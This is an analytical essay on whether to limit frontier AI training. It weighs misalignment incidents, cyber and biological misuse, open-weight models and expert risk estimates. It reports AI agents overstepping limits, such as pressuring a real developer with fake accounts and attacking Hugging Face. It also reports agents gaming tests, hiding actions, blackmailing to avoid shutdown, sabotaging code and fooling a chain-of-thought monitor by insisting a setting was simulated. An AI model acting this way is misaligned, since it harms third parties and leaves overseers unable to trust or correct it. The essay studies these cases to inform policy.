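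A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives a better idea of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves when it has the opportunity. The institute deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. That rate is for a model that had its usual safeguards off and was told to carry out an attack, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

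### Recklessness and lasting hostile goals

A reckless agent does harm because it gives too little weight to anything outside its task. It would have no reason to do harm if it had no task or could finish the task honestly. An agent with a lasting hostile goal would keep that goal from one task to the next and would have reason to hide it from people. The 2026 incidents are good evidence of recklessness. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four cases and no attempt to evade oversight. The agents at OpenAI did try to hide what they were doing, but for the sake of a test score.

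Staged experiments have produced behaviour closer to the older fear. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes tests from the year before in which models from several companies would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. In the paper's new tests, frontier models sabotaged code and assisted fraud. These results show that models can behave this way in situations designed to elicit it. They provide little evidence about how often models would do so unprompted, or whether the behaviour reflects any stable aim.

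The incidents therefore support a pause more strongly than an indefinite ban. A reckless model with enough access is sufficient reason to want time for better checks, but developers may be able to correct recklessness. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly about 30 per cent of the time.

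That improvement may be smaller than it looks. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and in this test they were right. Anthropic and the UK institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether its successors behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested. The finding of no hostile goals is uncertain for a similar reason. A model that had such a goal and was skilled enough to conceal it would look much like one without it, so the finding is only as reliable as the methods used to look for such goals.

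### Whether developers can tell that a model is safe

Those methods have a poor recent record. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal how severe Mythos 5's misalignment was. Anthropic later tested the incident on a new monitor that reads chains of thought for signs of sabotage. The monitor missed it because it also accepted the model's insistence that everything was simulated. However, the filters that Anthropic ships with Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

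Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are nonetheless unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It rated the risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted. The report argues that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment pervading a model's behaviour would probably have shown up by now, and that safeguards would probably stop much of what remains. The limitations it lists include that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that dangerous traits could change suddenly with scale.

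METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low in July, though only as a best guess. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

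METR's reason for agreeing supports the link between larger training runs and danger that Sanders's essay assumed without argument. If a model is safe because it is too weak to do great harm, there is less reason to think each more capable model is safe. The link is still conditional, because better safeguards could keep more capable models safe. Jurkovic and colleagues were also assessing only one company's report, in what they call a "relatively lightweight" review. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

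Ajeya Cotra, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, thinks the whole field has this problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. If she is right, a rule that lets training resume once a developer has proved its model safe would currently have no agreed standard of proof.

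Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reached a similar judgement. His September essay, *An Alien Mind*, warns that no laboratory's alignment and monitoring are good enough to keep scaling responsibly at "maximum speed" for much longer. Pachocki sees unreleased models and failures that outsiders do not, and the admission is awkward for his employer. It is still one expert's judgement rather than a measurement. The warning is about scaling at maximum speed, so it supports slowing down but leaves open whether anyone should stop.

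Someone can think current models behave well and still worry seriously about later ones. In November 2025, an Anthropic researcher, evhub (2025), called most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* but remained very worried about future ones. The incidents of 2026 make "pretty well aligned" look too generous, at least for agents given security work. They don't show that the harder problems he was worried about in future models have arrived.

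### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The best outside evidence on recursive self-improvement comes from METR's study of a single company, Anthropic. After about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff, METR concluded in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed that much of the gain came from AI itself.

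The measurement covers "well-specified tasks", which a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. METR's staff also disagreed among themselves. Readers cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help competitors. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

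In October, by contrast, the AI laboratory Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. But at the end of November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

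Things may have changed in those few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely for any help AI gives its developers. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend, while he gave no figure. Anthropic could also be getting more out of its models than Google does, or measuring progress in a way that makes them look better.

Writing code is only part of research, and the models are much weaker at having new ideas. In October the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task,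 but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are little evidence of an ability to invent. METR (2026) had found a related weakness in June when it tested Mythos 5 before release. On an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. METR judged that the model probably could not automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

A doubling of pace at Anthropic and a failure to invent at Epoch are compatible. Suppose AI speeds up a share *f* of research work by a factor of *s* and leaves the rest to people. Engineers use a formula known as Amdahl's law for the overall gain:

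Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes 60 per cent of the work ten times faster, the work as a whole goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI made that 60 per cent instantaneous, the work would go only 2.5 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 40 per cent at their old speed. The acceleration would therefore level off until models could do the part that Epoch tested, and then this limit would no longer hold.

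How much time safety teams lose depends on whether the acceleration levels off. If the pace stays at double, they have half as much time, but if it keeps doubling, they lose half of what remains each time. METR found no shortage of compute or data holding Anthropic back, and staff described "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon contribute on its own to the most important parts of training. So the premise that self-improvement may shorten the time for repairs has moderate support, from one company, while the claim that AI progress is already speeding itself up has much less.

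More testing may not settle this soon. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. By November, METR researchers had surveyed public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A regulator that waited for a clear measurement before acting might therefore get it late.

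In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, all the authors expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow progress. Before the update, even the author with the shortest timeline had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50 per cent. The authors' estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 now range from 35 to 65 per cent.

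Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. The forecast mostly extends that estimate and adds little independent support. The forecast would be wrong if the gain levelled off as in the calculation above, or if Google's steady trend proved typical. But even 35 per cent, the bottom of the range, is high enough to matter to anyone who thinks the checks on models are as weak as METR found. Drafting a law, setting up a regulator and negotiating with other countries could easily take longer than the thirteen months left before 2028.

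## Judging the risk of deliberate misuse

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. A model could also cause a catastrophe by doing what a malicious person asks, and the argument for this risk doesn't depend on the disputed premises about goals and power-seeking. Obedience doesn't protect against misuse, because a model that faithfully followed every instruction would be ideal for someone who wanted to cause harm.

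The case for worrying depends on uplift, which is what a model adds to what attackers could already do with search engines, existing tools and older models. Suppose N₀ groups attempt an attack each year without the model and each succeeds with probability q₀, and that with the model these figures become N₁ and q₁. If each success does harm H, the model adds

(N₁q₁ − N₀q₀) × H

per year. A hundred groups that succeed one time in ten carry out ten attacks. If the model doubles their success rate, they carry out twenty. If it instead makes attacking so cheap that a thousand groups try, at the old success rate, they carry out a hundred. A model can therefore add a great deal of harm without being any better than the best human attackers.

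### Cyberattacks

Analyses by AI companies indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in their operations, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts. When the review came out in February, people still had to do much of the work. Fully autonomous attacks "remain limited", as TechInformed quotes the review, because models could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks.

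That judgement needed revising within two months. In April the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, on a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done, and averaged 22 steps across all attempts. It also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on separate expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon scored about as well on AISI's expert tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so the gain did not depend on one company's methods.

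The simulated network was an easier target than a well-run real one, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it initial access. The test measured the model's own capability. AISI did not compare human attackers with and without the model, so how much it would help them can only be inferred.

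The inference is fairly safe because the attempts are cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, and the model got halfway through the same exercise on average. This may add little to what a skilled criminal gang can already do, but it greatly helps people who could never have hired an expert for 20 hours.

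### Biological weapons

There is less evidence about biological misuse than about cyberattacks, but the possible harm is much greater. Victims of a cyberattack can usually restore their systems, but nobody can recall a released pathogen that spreads from person to person.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is weaker than finding that they would. According to Inside Privacy, the review also says that models can write laboratory instructions and troubleshoot experiments, but that it is substantially uncertain how much this raises the real-world risk, given the practical barriers to making such weapons. Models now beat PhD-level experts on some of the chemistry and biology tests in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends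 Report*, but answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it.

By June 2026 Anthropic was worried about misuse by experts as well as novices. It tested whether its models could predict how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without being trained for the task. The company notes that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, but that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of weapons-related questions and was no longer certain this was enough.

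Specialised biological AI tools can also be misused. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's summary of the review, says that 23 per cent of the best-performing tools have high potential for misuse and that 61.5 per cent of those are fully open-source. Only 3 per cent of the 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards. Most such tools are far smaller than frontier language models, so a compute cap aimed at the frontier would not cover them.

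Few groups would attempt a biological attack, and without AI their chance of success is close to zero. The estimate from the formula above therefore depends almost entirely on how much a model raises that chance, which remains very uncertain, and on the harm from a successful attack, which could be millions of deaths.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to fix such flaws before other developers had similar models.

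Anthropic gave access to the members of a programme described in its *Project Glasswing*. They included launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June members had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The company then added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

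Sceptics suspected that Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities were overhyped, because GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests and no disaster had followed its launch. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished vulnerability discovery (finding a weakness in software) from exploit development (turning a known weakness into a working attack). Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two had looked level partly because some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because some tests were too easy to separate them.

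Epoch was less sure about discovery. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had just given its partners a lot of free computing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar amount. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thinks the model's advantage in discovery is more that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter. Epoch still concluded that if such capabilities became widely available, defenders would have to patch software much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

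On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen its conversations and pass most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic says outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way round the classifiers, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic provided Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, only to vetted organisations.

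Only a week before the launch, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for general access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the company went from judging no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months.

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models because researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this bypass gave attackers no uplift, since weaker models, including one that anyone could download, found the same flaws. Anthropic is judging its own product in making this argument. Its response also shows what a company can do with a model it hosts. It suspended access, trained a new classifier that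 blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and restored the service on 1 July.

Other companies' safeguards may be weaker. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of general bypasses in models from xAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Both companies can still fix these bypasses.

### Models that anyone can download

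Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run privately on suitable hardware. This helps hospitals, researchers and others who don't want to send their data to an AI company. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can't monitor them or recall the model. The safeguards may also be weak to begin with. The Next Web reports that when the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test.

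Open-weight models trail the best closed models, and estimates of the gap vary. In July AISI put it at four to seven months for cyber skills, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests of various abilities but eight to ten on private ones, so public tests may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. An open-weight model nonetheless matched Mythos 5 in about five months. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach that level.

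This lag makes misuse a reason to limit training. However well a company guards its model, the protection lasts only until someone publishes an equally capable one. If that takes L months and defenders need D months to prepare, attackers have D − L months to use the freely available capability before defences are ready. With a lag of five months, a flaw that takes three months to fix everywhere causes no exposure, while one that takes a year leaves seven months. For a new pathogen, D could be several years. If nobody can stop the later release, the exposure can be prevented only before anyone trains a model that capable.

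Restricting hacking skill alone is difficult because it comes with general ability. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity as "a direct result" of its skill at coding and working as an agent. A developer that keeps improving a model's coding will probably improve its hacking too.

However, the argument works only if the limit binds the developers who publish weights. If only the closed companies stopped just short of a dangerous level, open-weight developers could keep training and reach it some months later. Defenders would then get the capability at the same time as attackers. Open-weight developers might also slow down, since some of them train on the closed models' outputs, but they wouldn't necessarily stop. Many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so the limit would require diplomacy as well as law.

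A ban on publishing the weights of models that fail a misuse test would address the danger more directly than a training limit. Companies could still train such models and sell guarded access to them, so a ban would cost much less than a pause. The Trump administration appears to be considering rules for open models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). KrASIA reported that Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks for security checks, but defenders may need months. A release ban also does nothing about theft, and officials who discover a forbidden upload are too late to stop the weights from spreading. A training limit is the better tool against misuse only where governments can detect and stop a large training run but cannot prevent the resulting model from being leaked, stolen or published.

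### What defenders lose

People who defend computer systems reply that they need these models too. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents because safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated and told reporters that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

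Project Glasswing is a compromise that gives chosen defenders access to the strongest model without publishing its weights. But by June it had reached only about 200 organisations, while Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need such tools.

Access alone doesn't fix software either. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and repairing flaws. A published repair can also help an attacker by showing where the flaw was. In a study summarised on Epoch AI's page, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Papadatos's point about speed therefore applies even to well-equipped defenders.

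So far the damage has been smaller than some people feared. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had been released in April. He had argued that GLM-5.3 was just as capable and that little had changed more than a month after Z.ai published it. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software, called "Black October", followed. Lambert largely stands by his view but is nervous about it.

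His evidence is weaker than it looked. If GLM-5.3 trailed the closed frontier by six or seven months when it came out, it was probably closer in capability to the models of early 2026 than to Mythos Preview. According to AISI, the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 arrived only in November, so there has been little time to see what happens when a model that capable is openly available. Black October is also ambiguous, because a rise in reported flaws partly reflects defenders finding and fixing them.

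For cyberattacks, the evidence so far supports faster patching, wider access for defenders and perhaps a delay before anyone publishes model weights. It gives little reason to stop developing closed frontier models, which give defenders a head start. The loss-of-control argument does support stopping them, since it mainly concerns the most capable models, whoever runs them.

Biological misuse is a stronger reason to limit training. There is no equivalent of a security update for people, and vaccines or better detection could take far longer than the five months between Mythos 5 and the open-weight model that matched it. But biology is also where uplift is least certain. Controlled trials comparing how far people get in real laboratory work with and without a model would do more to settle this than another written test.

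## Weighing catastrophe against the benefits of going ahead

A training limit could be justified even if catastrophe is unlikely, because the possible loss is so large. But advanced AI might save more lives than it puts at risk, so a limit could be a mistake even if catastrophe is fairly likely. To decide, a government needs a rough estimate of the probability of catastrophe and a way to weigh the risk against the benefits.

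### What experts think the probability is

The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). In October 2023, Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 per cent of researchers put the chance of an outcome this bad at 10 per cent or more.

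For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on earlier forecasting questions) in May and June 2026. It asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 10 per cent if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and at 2 per cent if progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. The difference of eight percentage points is a rough upper bound on how much a limit on training could reduce the risk, since few limits would slow progress that much.

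Other estimates are much higher or lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty that proposes a compute cap, quotes Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of 20 per cent and Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3 per cent.

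### Why the estimates differ, and what they are worth

The estimates differ partly because they concern different events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk, but a catastrophe could be either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. The median expert on the institute's panel gave 1 per cent by 2030, even with rapid progress.

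Answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50 per cent to a slightly altered version of the researchers' question. People who attend an event about extinction are more likely to be worried about it already.

Small changes in wording can change survey answers greatly. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would outperform people at every task and others when machines could do every occupation. These are nearly the same event, yet the researchers forecast a 50 per cent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Researchers also gave slightly higher probabilities to extinction through loss of control of AI than to extinction from AI in general, although loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. In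 a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave the risk of human extinction as a percentage had a median answer of 5 per cent. The median was about 750,000 times smaller when they had to give it as a "1 in X" chance.

Critics also doubt that anyone has the right expertise. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting. Superforecasters have that skill, but they earned their reputation on questions whose answers were soon known. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the 2022 tournament, as noticing nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only some of the participants.

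Forecasters can check their shorter-term predictions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes. The group's median forecasts on tests of AI research skill were mostly accurate. Other forecasts look too slow. In spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2030 a model would succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time. By December the strongest models often finished tasks of that length, though perhaps not yet 80 per cent of the time. We can't infer much from either record about forecasts of extinction, because someone who correctly predicts the pace of AI may still be wrong about its consequences.

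Asking AI systems can't settle the matter either. When Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models, the median answer was 10 per cent, and the answers varied far less than people's do. Nearly a fifth of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the answers probably repeated what people had already written.

It is therefore hard to defend a risk estimate of 5 per cent over one of 15 per cent, or either over 1 per cent. The estimates are good evidence that many informed people take the danger seriously, but weak evidence of its size. They also do not show what these people would do about it. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35 per cent chose a slower pace and 39 per cent a faster one. We therefore need to see which decisions change across the range of estimates.

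### Extinction against economic growth

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, sets the risk against higher living standards. In his first model, each year of running advanced AI raises everyone's consumption at a rate g but carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society should keep going until

v(c) = g/δ

where c is consumption per person and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption at about $40,000 a year, so v is now about 6. If AI brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk each year, g/δ is 10, and AI is worth running until v has risen from 6 to 10.

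How long that takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and v rises from 6 to 10 only once people are 55 times as rich. That takes 40 years, and the total risk is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33 per cent. When γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and v reaches 10 after consumption has grown by just 57 per cent. Society should then stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, g/δ is 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, so the AI should never run.

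Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the moment people start using the AI. The highest acceptable risk is

δ\* = 1 − U₀/U₁

where U₀ is society's expected wellbeing without the AI and U₁ is its wellbeing if the gamble succeeds. He starts from 2 per cent growth and a death rate of 1 per cent a year.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
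| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Jones considers a γ of at least 2 more plausible, partly because a γ of 1 or less would justify almost any gamble on infinite wealth. In the lower two rows, even infinite consumption is worth only a small risk, because rich people gain little from consuming more. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. A lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction both give people more years, so the ceiling on the value of consumption doesn't apply.

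These benefits are larger than most experts expect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert thinks rapid AI progress would bring growth of 5 per cent a year in advanced economies by 2050 and an American life expectancy of 95 years in 2100, compared with 85 if progress were slow. With γ at 2, growth of 5 per cent and a tenth fewer deaths, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of about 8 per cent. Many of the estimates above are close to that figure, so on these assumptions the decision could go either way.

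Jones also compares using the AI with never using it, and acknowledges that it might be better to wait until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024) extended the model to let a pause improve safety. After he corrected an error in his code in 2025, pausing was better than not pausing in some of the model's cases.

### Extinction against ordinary death

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) starts from the roughly 170,000 people who already die every day. He thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, so he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and likens building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

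In his simplest model, launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability p and otherwise gives everyone much longer lives. It raises the life expectancy of people now alive if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any p below about 97 per cent. The 40 is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth, 73 years, minus the median age. The 1,400 is how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year.

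The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends almost entirely on the assumed 1,400 years of remaining life. If superintelligence raised remaining lifespan only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. If it added ten years, the gap in the American forecasts above, the limit would be 20 per cent. Those forecasts are for AI that matches or beats the best humans, and Bostrom may be right that superintelligence would do far more. But the 97 per cent limit follows from assuming that it would practically abolish ageing.

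The simple model also offers only two choices, now or never. Bostrom's next model adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Launching at once is then best for the living only if

p ≤ (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r is how fast the risk falls. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 per cent, to match 40 years of remaining life. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, the limit falls from 97 per cent to about 19. People who face a 50 per cent risk should wait a little over nine years, until it has dropped to that level. If safety work removes only a hundredth of the risk each year, waiting achieves so little that the limit is about 69 per cent.

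How long to wait before launching superintelligence also depends on other assumptions. People who dislike gambling with the years they already have should wait longer, while those who expect life after superintelligence to be much better should wait less. If researchers can test the system, they should launch soon after good results and hold back after bad ones.

In the more detailed models, safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study and slows again when they have solved the easier problems. The best plan is often to finish the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before wide use, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is an argument for delaying the use of a finished system and against most limits on training it. It assumes that developers can safely hold and study the system during the pause, which people who accept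 the loss-of-control argument deny.

### What a year's delay has to achieve

Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 per cent is too high for a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year. The average person may have 40 years left, but most of the deaths come towards the end of that period. With 0.75 per cent in the formula and safety improving by a tenth a year, the highest risk of catastrophe that justifies launching at once drops from 19 per cent to about 6. For waits of several decades, 2.5 per cent is more realistic because the people alive today will be much older by then.

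Suppose the risk of catastrophe, p, is 20 per cent. Someone alive today then has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the benefits if the launch happens now. If it happens a year later and the delay cuts the risk by x, the chance is 0.9925 × (0.80 + x), because 0.75 per cent of people will have died while waiting. This is more than 0.80 when x is above about 0.006, so the delay improves the chance for people alive today if it lowers the risk from 20 per cent to about 19.4 per cent or less.

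The same calculation for other starting risks gives these results:

| Risk if launched now | Cut needed from a year's delay | Share of the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.38% (superforecasters, 2022) | 0.75 points | Impossible |
| 5% (median AI researcher, 2023) | 0.72 points | 14% |
| 10% | 0.68 points | 7% |
| 20% (Bengio, 2023) | 0.60 points | 3% |
| 50% (Harvard audience) | 0.38 points | Under 1% |

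The disagreement between forecasters therefore matters most at the bottom of the range. Anyone who agrees with the superforecasters should reject the delay on these terms, because even removing all the risk would not make up for the deaths the delay would cause. If the risk is 20 per cent or more, modest progress on safety is enough to justify a delay. How much progress a month of delay would bring is a separate question.

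The calculation leaves a lot out. It treats catastrophe as the death of everyone, whereas the researchers' 5 per cent includes disempowerment, which some people might survive and some might consider worse than death. It assumes that delaying the launch by a year delays every cure by a year, although today's AI could keep contributing to medicine during a pause. It omits any new danger that arises during the wait, such as an engineered pandemic. It also assumes that success immediately gives everyone a very long life.

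That last assumption favours going ahead. Suppose superintelligence adds ten years to each life instead. At a risk of 20 per cent, a year's delay takes 0.06 years from the average person's life expectancy (0.75 per cent × 80 per cent × 10 years). But it also postpones a 20 per cent chance of death by a year, which adds 0.2 years. The delay would then benefit people alive today even if safety didn't improve.

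### Counting people who do not exist yet

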